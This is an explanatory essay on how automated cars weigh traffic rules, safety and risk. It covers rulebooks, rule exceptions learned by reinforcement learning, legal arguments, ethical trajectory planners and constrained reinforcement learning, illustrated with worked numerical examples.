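A van has broken down on a city street, next to a solid centre line that traffic may not cross, and a cyclist has stopped beside it to help. An automated car pulls up behind them. It can wait for the tow truck, cross the line and pass with plenty of room, or stay inside the line and pass half a metre from the cyclist. The table gives invented scores for each option, and lower is better in every column.

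| Option | Chance of a collision | Clearance missing (below 1.5 m) | Time across the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 s |
| Cross the line | 2 in a million | 0 | 4 s | 6 s |
| Squeeze past | 50 in a million | 1 m | 0 | 6 s |

No option is best in every column, so somebody has to decide how the columns compare.

### Weights or strict priorities

Reinforcement learning usually puts a price on each column and adds up the results. Suppose the car pays 1 point for each one-in-a-million chance of a collision, 20 points per metre of missing clearance, 5 points per second across the line and half a point per second of delay:

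$$\begin{aligned}
\text{wait} &= 0.5\times 600 = 300\\
\text{cross} &= 2 + 5\times 4 + 0.5\times 6 = 25\\
\text{squeeze} &= 50 + 20\times 1 + 0.5\times 6 = 73
\end{aligned}$$

The car crosses the line. If the tow truck were 30 seconds away, the penalty for waiting would be only 15 points and the car would wait. Most people would probably accept both decisions.

But when steady oncoming traffic rules out crossing, the car will squeeze past, at a penalty of 73 points, once the expected delay exceeds 146 seconds. An engineer could multiply the penalties for collision risk and clearance by ten, but the car would still squeeze past once the expected delay exceeded about 23 minutes. In general, if a violation adds $P$ points and each second of delay adds $w$, then for any finite $P$ the car commits the violation whenever that saves more than $P/w$ seconds.

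Training programs often discount later rewards, which limits the total penalty for a delay. With a discount factor of 0.997 per step, a penalty of one point per step that continues forever adds up to $1/(1-0.997)$, or about 333 points. Avoiding the delay never justifies a violation with a larger penalty. But if crossing the line has such a penalty, the car will stay behind the van forever, even on an empty road.

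The alternative is a strict priority order, also called a *lexicographic* order because it works like alphabetical order in a dictionary. The car compares its options on the most important rule and uses the next rule only if the best options tie. If the order is collision risk, clearance, line crossing, then delay, the car waits because waiting has the lowest collision risk, however long the tow truck takes.

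Moving delay above line crossing doesn't help, because the comparison ends at the first column. Estimated risks almost never tie exactly, so the lower rules hardly ever affect the choice. The remedy is a threshold for acceptable risk, which the EU's clause on human life also needed. If any collision risk below, say, 5 in a million counts as zero, waiting and crossing tie on collision risk and on clearance, but the car still waits because of the line rule.

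To get the car moving, the engineer needs another rule, such as one against staying blocked for more than 60 seconds. If this rule ranked first, the car would squeeze past the cyclist whenever oncoming traffic kept it from crossing the line. If it ranked last, it would change nothing. If it ranked below clearance but above line crossing, the car would cross the line after a minute if the road was clear, but would never squeeze past the cyclist.

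### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy gave such rankings a general form in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule is a function $r$ that gives a possible outcome $x$ a violation score of zero or more. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road.

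The way a rule is scored determines what the car does when it has to break that rule. If a speed-limit rule scores 1 for any speeding, a car that has to exceed the limit gets the same score whether it does so briefly or for the whole trip. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the seconds above the limit instead, or multiplying them by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car still brakes when it cannot avoid the impact.

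The order may be *partial*, which means that some pairs of rules have no ranking. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some higher-ranked } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In words, wherever $x$ does worse, it must do better on something more important.

A rulebook might rank both line crossing and delay below safety without ranking them against each other. If the small collision risk is treated as zero, waiting and crossing tie on every higher-ranked rule. Waiting does worse on delay and crossing does worse on the line rule, so neither is at least as good as the other and the rulebook leaves the choice open. Once somebody ranks the line rule above delay, waiting is the better choice. If every rule has its own place in a single ranking, the comparison becomes the lexicographic order.

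Censi and colleagues also use a blocked lane as an example. The obstacle blocks one trajectory, another stays in the lane but passes close to the obstacle, and two more leave the lane by different amounts. Their rulebook ranks blockage highest and path length lowest, with clearance and lane keeping in between and unranked against each other. The blocked trajectory is the worst, and the shorter of the two that leave the lane is better than the longer one. The close pass can't be compared with either of those two until someone ranks clearance against lane keeping.

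A developer may refine a rulebook by ranking two unranked rules, merging equally ranked rules into one score, or adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these operations reverses a strict preference in the original. They suggest that national regulation, based on public discussion, should ideally set the priorities, and developers should settle whatever remains open. This would help accountability, because anyone could see whether the public or the company had made each choice.

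The proof covers the ranking of the rules but not how the car measures each one. Censi and colleagues propose learning some parameters, such as the minimum clearance, from local driving data. They argue that this can never compromise safety, even if the data are malicious, because the safety rules stay at the top. That is too optimistic, because if the car learns that 30 centimetres is enough clearance, the collision rule intervenes only if the car predicts that the cyclist will wobble.

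Priorities can also make a collision worse. In an experiment on the company's test platform, Censi and colleagues gave the planner false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a crash. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because that gave it more distance to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. This second ranking protects the manufacturer from legal liability but makes the crash harder. On these figures, the car would still have been travelling at about 4 m/s at impact.

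### Exceptions in a learned policy

A rulebook suits a planner that lists several trajectories and compares them. In reinforcement learning, the ranking has to become part of the reward.

Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, tried this with a blocked lane. German law generally forbids drivers to cross a solid line but, as the team describes it, makes an exception when something blocks their lane. The team built 1,000 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, each with an object somewhere along an 80-metre route. The main algorithm was DreamerV3, which learns a model of its surroundings and trains on sequences that the model predicts. The policy takes an overhead image of the road as input and chooses how far to the side its next trajectory should end.

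The reward includes three rules: avoid collisions, stay in the lane and stay on the road. Each normally has a coefficient of 1. Near an obstacle, the lane and road coefficients drop to 0.1, while the collision coefficient stays at 1. If the lane rule's separate scaling factor is 1, driving 20 metres outside the lane reduces the reward by 20 points normally and by 2 points near an obstacle. Reaching the end of the route in the correct lane adds 60 points.

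This turns the rulebook back into a weighted sum and removes the strict priority. Even with the full penalty, the policy gains 40 points by leaving the lane and finishing. That may be why a version trained without the exception also learned to pass obstacles, though less well. Versions that controlled the steering and acceleration directly almost never finished, with or without the rulebook, so most of the improvement came from having the policy choose trajectories.

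Qin (2023) reports success in more than 70% of evaluation runs after sufficient training in *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions*, the master's thesis behind the paper. The car drove at only 20 to 30 km/h. In most of the failures, it returned to its lane too early and hit the obstacle. In others, it changed lanes too late, or left the road and hit something at the roadside. The reward may have encouraged the roadside crashes, because the exception also reduced the penalty for leaving the road, although the legal exception concerns only the line.

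Deciding when the exception applies is harder. In the experiment, the simulator switched the coefficients within 10 metres of the obstacle, a range that Qin set largely by intuition. The policy received no signal of this switch and had to act on the image. Because the obstacles in its training scenarios were meant to be passed, training did not require it to distinguish a broken-down van from the last vehicle in a queue at a red light. A human driver tells them apart by hazard lights, a raised bonnet or the traffic further ahead. A policy that can't do so may overtake the queue on the wrong side of the road.

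### Who decides when the law gives way

In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) argue that automated vehicles should have wider freedom to break rules for safety. They examine two cases, exceeding the speed limit and mounting the pavement. Human drivers already use discretion, for instance when they pass a red light to let an ambulance through, and the police overlook many small breaches. But an automated vehicle records its own speed, so every breach can be discovered. Reed and colleagues think lawmakers cannot write a rule for every such situation. They also doubt that a policy could learn the right exceptions from examples, because collisions are rare and the policy could not justify what it had learned.

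They propose *ethical goal functions*, which Reed Mobility (2023) describes as a mathematical description of society's expectations. Government bodies would define the function with advice from citizens, adapt it to each region and revise it with experience. The vehicle would then choose the action with the best score. Leon Kester, one of the paper's authors, says in Flinders University's *How robots can rule roads* (2021) that vehicles could optimise within boundaries fixed in advance, without an endless list of scenarios and instructions. In the broken-down van example, a goal function that penalised blocked streets would let the car cross the line even if no legislator had thought of the case.

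The main objection is that the car, and therefore its manufacturer, would decide when the law applies. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) argues that American law already contains most of the exceptions anyone needs. Courts accept a defence of *necessity* when someone breaks a rule to prevent greater harm. In a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (Prakken) examines similar exceptions and conflicts in Dutch law.

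D'Amato and colleagues reduce the car's obligations to three rules, in order of priority: maintain its duty of care to all road users, actively avoid harm, and follow the traffic code. They find no clear legal defence for breaking an unambiguous rule outside cases such as necessity, even if human drivers do it every day. Strict compliance also gives legislators more control, because a new speed limit would directly change how automated vehicles drive.

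Under these rules, the car behind the van has to wait. Squeezing past would breach its duty of care to the cyclist, and crossing would breach the traffic code without protecting anyone. Waiting is reasonable if the van moves within seconds, but not if it blocks the lane all afternoon. The law itself can solve this problem, as the German exception for blocked lanes does. America's model traffic code likewise requires a vehicle to stay in its lane only "as nearly as practicable".

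Reed and colleagues can reply that governments would define the goal function, so manufacturers would not be making the law. That answers only part of the objection, because manufacturers would still supply the risk estimates. With the prices above, a car whose software estimates the risk of crossing at 2 in a million would cross if the expected wait exceeded 50 seconds. If another company's software estimated the risk at 20 in a million, its car would cross only if the expected wait exceeded 86 seconds. Both cars would follow the same official function but break the law after different expected waits. The proposal also lets manufacturers distinguish their products by "brand values", which adds a choice that no legislator has made.

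A written exception takes longer to adopt, but a court can check it without examining the car's risk model. Goal functions make more sense in emergencies, when the car has no time to wait and the law often already excuses the breach. Other drivers must also be able to predict what the car will do. Reed and colleagues cite Noah Goodall's finding that other vehicles rear-end automated ones 4.8 times as often as human-driven ones, possibly because of where and when the automated vehicles stop.

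### Risk that somebody has to bear

When the car is allowed to pass the cyclist, some risk remains. Moving further out gives the cyclist more room but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic, which transfers risk from the cyclist to the car's passengers and the oncoming drivers. Neither the traffic code nor a rule against collisions specifies how much risk each person should bear.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that makes this division explicit. It generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each creates for every road user:

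$$R_i = p_i \times H_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of a collision involving person $i$, calculated from a neural network's predictions of where other road users will go. The harm $H_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the chance of serious injury, estimated from American crash data. The planner uses the highest risk along the trajectory.

Harm depends heavily on how much a person's speed changes at impact. If a 1,500-kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary 75-kg pedestrian, the model's formula gives

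$$\Delta v_{\text{pedestrian}} = \frac{1500}{1575}\times 10 = 9.5\ \text{m/s}, \qquad \Delta v_{\text{car}} = \frac{75}{1575}\times 10 = 0.5\ \text{m/s}$$

The planner first looks for trajectories that keep the risk below a maximum acceptable level. Among these, it minimises a cost made up of risk, travel time and discomfort. If it finds no acceptable trajectory, it ignores travel time and comfort and minimises the risk cost alone. For $n$ people, that cost is

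$$J = w_B\,\frac{\sum_i R_i}{n} + w_E\,\frac{\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|}{n(n-1)/2} + w_M\big(\max_i H_i\big)^{\gamma} - w_B\sum_i r_i R_i$$

The term weighted by $w_E$ measures how unequally the trajectory divides the risk, and the term before it is the average risk. The $w_M$ term depends only on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. This idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The exponent $\gamma$, which must be at least 1, reduces the $w_M$ term's influence. The last term gives less weight to the risk of people who helped create the danger. Each person's responsibility $r_i$ lies between 0 and 1 but never reaches 1, because the planner would then ignore that person's risk in the total.

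Suppose the car can pass close to the cyclist or swing wide towards oncoming traffic. This example includes only the cyclist and the car's one passenger. Probabilities and risks are per million.

| | Pass close | Swing wide |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 8 × 0.5 = 4 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Passenger's risk | 5 × 0.2 = 1 | 5 × 0.6 = 3 |
| Average risk | **2.5** | 2.75 |
| Difference in risk | 3 | **0.5** |
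| Greatest possible harm | **0.5** | 0.6 |

The average term favours passing close, while the equality term favours swinging wide. With equal weights, they sum to 5.5 for the close pass and 3.25 for the wide one, so the car swings wide. The greatest-harm term can reverse this, so who bears the risk depends on its exponent $\gamma$, which few members of the public would think to ask about. With $\gamma = 20$, the term adds about 1 per million to the close pass and 37 to the wide one, and the car passes close. With $\gamma = 30$, it adds almost nothing to either, and the car swings wide again.

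The equality term can also lead the planner to endanger one person without helping another, which philosophers call *levelling down*. A third trajectory might leave the cyclist's risk at 4 but raise the passenger's from 1 to 3 by making a minor collision more likely. The average rises to 3.5 but the difference falls to 1, so the cost falls from 5.5 to 4.5. An engineer can prevent this by giving equality less than half the weight of the average, but Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests.

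The responsibility term also needs a correction, because the published formula divides total risk by the number of people, $n$, but doesn't divide the deduction for responsibility. If there are two people and one is a cyclist whose responsibility is 0.6, the cyclist's risk has a weight of $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$ in these two terms, so greater danger to the cyclist lowers the cost. This is probably a slip, because the paper says that the planner should never try to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. Dividing both terms by $n$ fixes it.

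Whether the term belongs there is disputable. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that including it is fair and discourages pedestrians from stepping in front of automated cars on the assumption that the cars will stop. They also assign every motor vehicle some responsibility for the danger it brings to the road. But they accept that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger. A small child who runs into the road has also broken a rule, and few parents would want the car to give the child's safety less weight.

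The three researchers ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the automated car's own risk, and with a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner created much less risk for other people than the selfish one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The risk to the car itself was similar, though a little had shifted onto it.

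The injuries in the simulated crashes supported this less clearly. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of crashes. They left out responsibility because the other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. TUM (2023), the university where the three worked, confirmed that all tests so far had been in simulation and announced road trials with a research vehicle. A more recent proposal, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), describes a planner that can switch between road users when choosing whose risk to minimise.

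### Rules on weighing lives

Choosing the weights in such a planner is an ethical decision, and public bodies have set some limits on it. A German government commission published an ethics code for automated driving in 2017. According to Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, its first two principles make safety for all road users the main purpose of automation and allow licensing only if the technology promises to reduce harm. The code's best-known rule, on unavoidable accidents, prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age or sex and forbids setting one victim off against another. It accepts general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

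Geisslinger's average risk fits that last permission in ordinary driving, when nobody is yet a victim. It fits less well in an unavoidable crash, when the planner minimises the risk cost alone. The average allows smaller benefits to several people to offset a large danger to one, which looks a lot like setting off victims against one another.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the European expert group's 2020 report by Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, treats such dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk. As Reed and colleagues summarise it, the report says that automated vehicles should at least not increase the harm to their users or to other people, compared with conventional driving. It also calls for careful thought about when a vehicle may break traffic rules. The standard for harm resembles Britain's test for each group of road users and has the same difficulty, because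 somebody has to calculate the benchmark.

Binding law covers less but is firmer. Annex II of the European Commission's 2022 regulation prohibits the system from providing for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also prohibits prioritizing the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside. Under a further clause, the system should take the vulnerability of road users into account.

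In a planner with an explicit cost function, both prohibitions are easy to encode. The engineer gives everyone the same weight, or gives people outside the vehicle at least as much weight as those inside, and leaves age and sex out of the harm model, as Geisslinger and colleagues did. An inspector can read the weights in the code. The clause on vulnerability is harder to encode. Treating cyclists as less protected than drivers is clearly acceptable, but an 80-year-old is also more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact. A planner that included this difference would account for vulnerability but also weight people by age. Waymo's release tests, which set a lower injury threshold for children than for adults, show that a company may have good reasons to consider age.

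A learned policy has no list of weights to inspect, and it can break either prohibition without any engineer intending it. For example, the zebra-crossing policy with the nine-point deduction drives past anyone who needs ten seconds or more to cross. On a 10-metre crossing, that includes a pedestrian who walks at 0.9 m/s but not one who walks at 1.4 m/s. The reward has no term for age or disability, but older and disabled people are more likely to walk slowly, so the policy will drive past them more often. The EU prohibition on personal characteristics may not cover this, because stopping would have avoided the risk.

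The choice of sensor can make a policy favour passengers despite the prohibition. If an engineer measures crash severity by the jolt the car records, hitting the pedestrian in the earlier calculation counts as a speed change of 0.5 m/s, although the pedestrian's speed changed by 9.5 m/s. A policy trained on that penalty would treat the collision as about as serious as a bump in a car park, and would choose hitting the pedestrian over hitting a wall. Measuring harm to each person separately avoids this problem.

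A policy trained by imitation may also have learned from drivers who stopped less readily for some groups of people, and it can copy this behaviour by relying on visible features such as clothing, height or skin colour. Removing age, sex and race from the inputs does not solve this when the main input is a camera image.

An engineer can test for this by running the same simulated scene twice and changing only the feature in question:

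$$\pi(s) = \pi(s') \quad \text{where } s' \text{ differs from } s \text{ only in a personal characteristic}$$

The test works well for skin colour, which should make no difference to the driving, but badly for a wheelchair, because the car ought to respond to someone who crosses more slowly and is harder to see behind a parked car. Protecting a wheelchair user equally may require different driving, so the engineer has to compare the risk each person ends up with.

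## Training under constraints with reinforcement learning

Once a duty has a formula, a training program can count how often the policy breaches it. The German safe-distance rule, for example, can produce a cost of 1 at every step where the car is too close and 0 otherwise. Constrained reinforcement learning searches for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping that cost within a limit. How much of the duty this constraint preserves depends mostly on what the limit applies to and the value the engineer chooses for it.

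### Turning a limit into a price

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a policy $\pi$ has two expected totals over a trip, one for the reward $r$ and one for the cost $c$:

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The policy should maximise $J_R(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi)\le d$, where $d$ is the limit. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to later violations as well as later rewards, although the law does not weigh violations by when they occur in a trip. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and there are ten time steps a second, a violation half a minute into the trip has about a twentieth of the weight of one at the start.

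*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a study of motion planning for automated cars, describes the Lagrangian approach as the most common way to solve such problems. It combines the reward and the constraint in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big), \qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

We can see why this works by imagining an opponent who picks the multiplier $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy's cost exceeds $d$, the opponent can raise $\lambda$ without bound and drive $L$ towards minus infinity. If the cost is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda=0$, which leaves $L=J_R$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest $J_R$ among those that respect the limit.

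Training works in the opposite order. It holds $\lambda$ fixed, improves the policy, then adjusts $\lambda$. In theory both orders lead to the same value, provided that the policy may choose at random and that some policy stays strictly below the limit. With $\lambda$ fixed, the policy simply maximises $J_R-\lambda J_C$, so $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. One round of training looks like this:

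1. The program runs the current policy on a batch of simulated trips and records the reward and cost at every step.
2. It averages the cost per trip. It also trains two networks, called critics, to predict the reward and the cost still to come from any state.
3. It makes an action more likely if the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost turned out better than the critics predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse.
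4. It changes the multiplier to $\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big)$, where $\hat J_C$ is the average cost and $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises if the policy broke the limit and falls if it had room to spare.

### Cutting in on one trip in five

Suppose a car reaches a long queue for a motorway exit. It can wait, which gains nothing and breaks no rule. Or it can cut in near the front, which gains 4 units of reward but forces another driver to brake hard 10% of the time, and each such case counts as a violation. The limit is 0.02 violations per trip. If the car cuts in with probability $p$, then

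$$J_R=4p, \qquad J_C=0.1p\le 0.02$$

so $p$ can be at most 0.2. The best policy cuts in on 20% of trips and earns 0.8 units on average.

With a multiplier of $\lambda$, each cut-in is worth $4-0.1\lambda$ after subtracting the penalty for the expected violation. The car should always cut in if $\lambda$ is below 40 and always wait if it is above 40. The two choices are equally good only at $\lambda=40$, which is why the solution has that multiplier.

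The training loop has trouble settling there. Suppose the step size is 100 and the policy fully adapts to each new value of $\lambda$. Training starts at $\lambda=0$, where the policy always cuts in and causes 0.1 violations per trip. $\lambda$ therefore rises by 8 a round and reaches 40 in the sixth. If the policy still cuts in when the options tie, $\lambda$ rises to 48. The policy then always waits, and $\lambda$ falls by 2 a round until it returns to 40 and the cycle repeats. Each cycle has one round of always cutting in and four of always waiting. The average over rounds is exactly 20%, but no single policy cuts in on 20% of trips. If an engineer stopped training in the wrong round, the car would always cut in and commit five times as many violations as the limit allows.

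Real algorithms change the policy gradually, so the swings are smoother but still happen. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains them with control theory. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations of the limit, so it keeps rising while the policy exceeds the limit and peaks only once the policy is back within it. By then the multiplier is too large, and the policy overcorrects.

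Their remedy treats the multiplier like a thermostat with three terms:

$$\lambda = K_P\,e + K_I\sum e + K_D\,\Delta e, \qquad e=\hat J_C-d$$

The middle term, the sum, is the old rule. The first term responds immediately to the current excess $e$, and the last responds to how fast the cost is changing, so the penalty weight can rise before the policy crosses the limit. In a simulated robot task where the old method oscillated throughout training, the new one damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. The three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ still have to be tuned.

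### An allowance that the policy spends in full

An expected-cost limit acts as an allowance for violations whenever breaking the rule increases reward. In the cut-in example, the best policy reaches the limit of 0.02 exactly instead of staying well below it, because fewer violations would mean less reward. The multiplier update also works against extra caution. Whenever the cost falls below $d$, the update lowers the penalty for a violation until breaking the rule is worthwhile again.

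Some researchers see this as a sign that training works. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to cross a grid with patches of lava, with a limit of 1% on stepping into it. With their preferred method, the violation rate rose towards the limit during training, and they approvingly describe the policy as using "its available cost budget". Their approval makes sense if the engineer regards a 1% violation rate as harmless, but much less sense if a violation means failing to yield to a pedestrian.

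Damage under an average limit can also vary a great deal from trip to trip. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a small problem in which each left turn brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage. Under an average damage limit of $c$, the best policy turns left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time, which makes the average damage exactly $c$. If $c$ is 5, about one run in six does at least 10 units of damage. The best policy that may never exceed 5 units does exactly 5 in every run.

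The randomness itself makes accountability harder. If the car waits on Monday and cuts in on Tuesday in the same situation, the manufacturer can explain the difference only as the result of a random draw.

An average also doesn't show where the violations happen. Suppose one trip in five passes a junction where cutting in gains 5 units instead of 4. The best policy then cuts in every time it passes that junction and nowhere else. The average violation rate is still 0.02, but the rate at that junction is 0.1. Engineers can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each place or group of road users, as Britain's sixth draft principle seems to require.

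### Fixed penalties and constrained policy optimisation

The simplest alternative is to deduct a fixed penalty for each violation. In the cut-in example, a penalty of 39 makes the car always cut in and a penalty of 41 makes it always wait. If the designer later raises the reward for saving time so that cutting in gains 5 units, the car with a penalty of 41 starts cutting in every time. Under the constraint, it would still cut in on 20% of trips, because the multiplier would rise to 50. A fixed penalty is like a pollution tax, which sets the price of emissions and lets the amount vary, while the constraint is like a cap, which limits the amount and lets the price vary.

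*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) found the same sensitivity in a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a penalty of 1, it violated the constraint heavily, and with a penalty of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn reward.

Their own method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), is the main alternative to the Lagrangian loop. It has no price that drifts from round to round. Before each update, it estimates how a change in the policy would affect reward and cost, then solves a small constrained problem:

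$$\max_{\pi}\ \Delta_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k)+\Delta_C(\pi)\le d, \quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

$\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_C$ are the estimated changes in reward and cost. The estimates come from trips driven by the current policy $\pi_k$, so they are reliable only for policies that behave much like it. The last condition therefore keeps the new policy within a *trust region* around $\pi_k$. $\bar D_{KL}$ measures how differently the two policies choose their actions, and $\delta$ sets the size of the region.

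A CPO policy that starts by cutting in on 5% of trips might move to 10%, then 15%, then 20%. The next step would push the estimated cost above 0.02, so the policy stays at 20%. It avoids the overshoot but ends up at the same allowance.

Achiam and colleagues prove that, after an update, the cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the most by which the new policy's choices are expected to change future cost in any state. The guarantee is real but very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. The practical algorithm also replaces the exact problem with simpler approximations. If it ends up above the limit anyway, it can switch to updates that only reduce the cost.

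In their simulations, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO stayed close to the limit throughout training. A Lagrangian method usually satisfied the limit by the end but often exceeded it during training. Starting with a very high multiplier prevented these violations but substantially reduced reward. However, Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in which simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better, and they are easier to implement.

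### Averages, probabilities, worst cases and every step

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes between limits on the expected total cost, limits on the probability of exceeding a threshold, and limits that apply at every step. "Safe" can refer to any of them. For example, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its policies stay safe throughout learning with high probability, where "safe" means that the expected cost is within the limit. The paper notes that the cost of a single run may still exceed that limit.

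A limit on the probability of any violation during a trip ignores how many violations occur. A car that runs fifty red lights on one trip in a hundred commits violations on only 1% of its trips but averages half a violation per trip. The probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the average number of violations, so a strict enough limit on the average also limits the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a well-chosen cumulative constraint can imply a probabilistic one, although the two are not equivalent. Limiting the average to meet a probability target may reduce reward unnecessarily. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives bounds which indicate that constraining the probability directly gives a better trade-off between safety and reward.

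*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst cases, such as the worst 10% of trips. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example in which 90 trips out of 100 cost nothing and the other 10 cost 100 each. The mean cost is 10, which satisfies a limit of 25, but the CVaR for the worst 10% is 100, four times the limit.

The strictest kind of limit must hold on every trip. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses it as a requirement that the total cost stay within a threshold with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) trains for this by including the remaining allowable cost in the state, so the policy can base its actions on it. If the threshold is zero, the rule must hold at every step of every trip.

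The table applies each limit to the cut-in example and pairs it with a legal duty that it could plausibly represent.

| Limit on | Formula | How often the car cuts in | Possible legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le 0.02$ | 20% of trips | An outcome standard for a fleet, such as the EU's indicative $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour |
| The probability of any violation | $P(C\ge 1)\le 0.02$ | 20% of trips | A permit condition on the share of trips with an offence |
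| The worst tenth of trips | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)\le 0.02$ | 2% of trips | The UN duty to avoid unreasonable risk, if a few terrible trips would breach it |
| Every step | $c(s_t,a_t)=0$ for all $t$ | Never | A prohibition, such as the ban on passing a stopped school bus |

The first two rows match only because the car can commit at most one violation per trip. In the third row, a CVaR of 0.02 over the worst tenth of trips means 0.002 violations per trip overall, so the car may cut in only a tenth as often.

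The stricter limits are closer to what people expect of a driver, but they can be very hard to meet. Tetteh and Fleming used five standard algorithms to train simulated robots to reach goals among hazards, with a limit of 25 on average cost. In the worst tenth of runs, the cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times that limit. Only one type of policy, trained with CPO, met the average limit. Its mean cost was 19, but its cost in the worst tenth of runs was 139, and it barely performed the task.

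The two researchers then tried stronger constraints, including some that targeted the tail directly. On the navigation tasks, the reward collapsed and the worst tenth of runs were still at more than five times the limit. On walking and running tasks, several methods controlled the tail without losing much reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled only if runs that are both safe and productive are common enough for the policy to rely on. Such runs are probably far more common on a quiet motorway than at a crowded junction.

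### Traffic rules as constraints on a German motorway

In *Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff of the Technical University of Munich tested the approach on formalised German traffic law. They used a Lagrangian method, despite the title. They turned the highD recordings into 2,000 scenarios of 40 seconds each and kept 30% for testing. In each scenario, the policy replaced one recorded vehicle and had to drive to that vehicle's destination. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and did not react to the policy's driving.

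The cost was 1 at every 0.04-second step in which the car broke at least one of three traffic rules, on safe distance (with the exception for cut-ins), unnecessary braking, and speed limits. The constraint capped the cumulative cost at 7.5 per scenario, or 0.3 seconds of violation if discounting is ignored. Collisions were penalized only through the reward, which gave 50 points for reaching the destination and deducted 20 for a collision and 20 for leaving the road.

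Wang and colleagues limited the CVaR of the cost, which they estimated from the cost's mean and variance, and adjusted the multiplier with the three-term method. They tested two settings, one averaging over the worst 50% of outcomes and the other over the worst 90%, which is close to the plain average. They trained each version twice and compared it with an earlier algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC).

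| Policy | Broke a rule | Collided | Left the road | Reached the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich method, worst half | 9% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 91.2% |
| Munich method, worst 90% | 11% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 91.3% |
| WCSAC, worst half | 9% | 4.0% | 45.9% | 47.3% |
| WCSAC, worst 90% | 9% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 81.0% |

All four policies obeyed all three rules more often than the recorded human drivers did. But one policy had a compliance rate of 91% even though it left the road in almost half of its tests. High compliance with such a short list of rules is weak evidence of good driving, because none of them forbids leaving the road, and a run that ends early leaves less time to break them.

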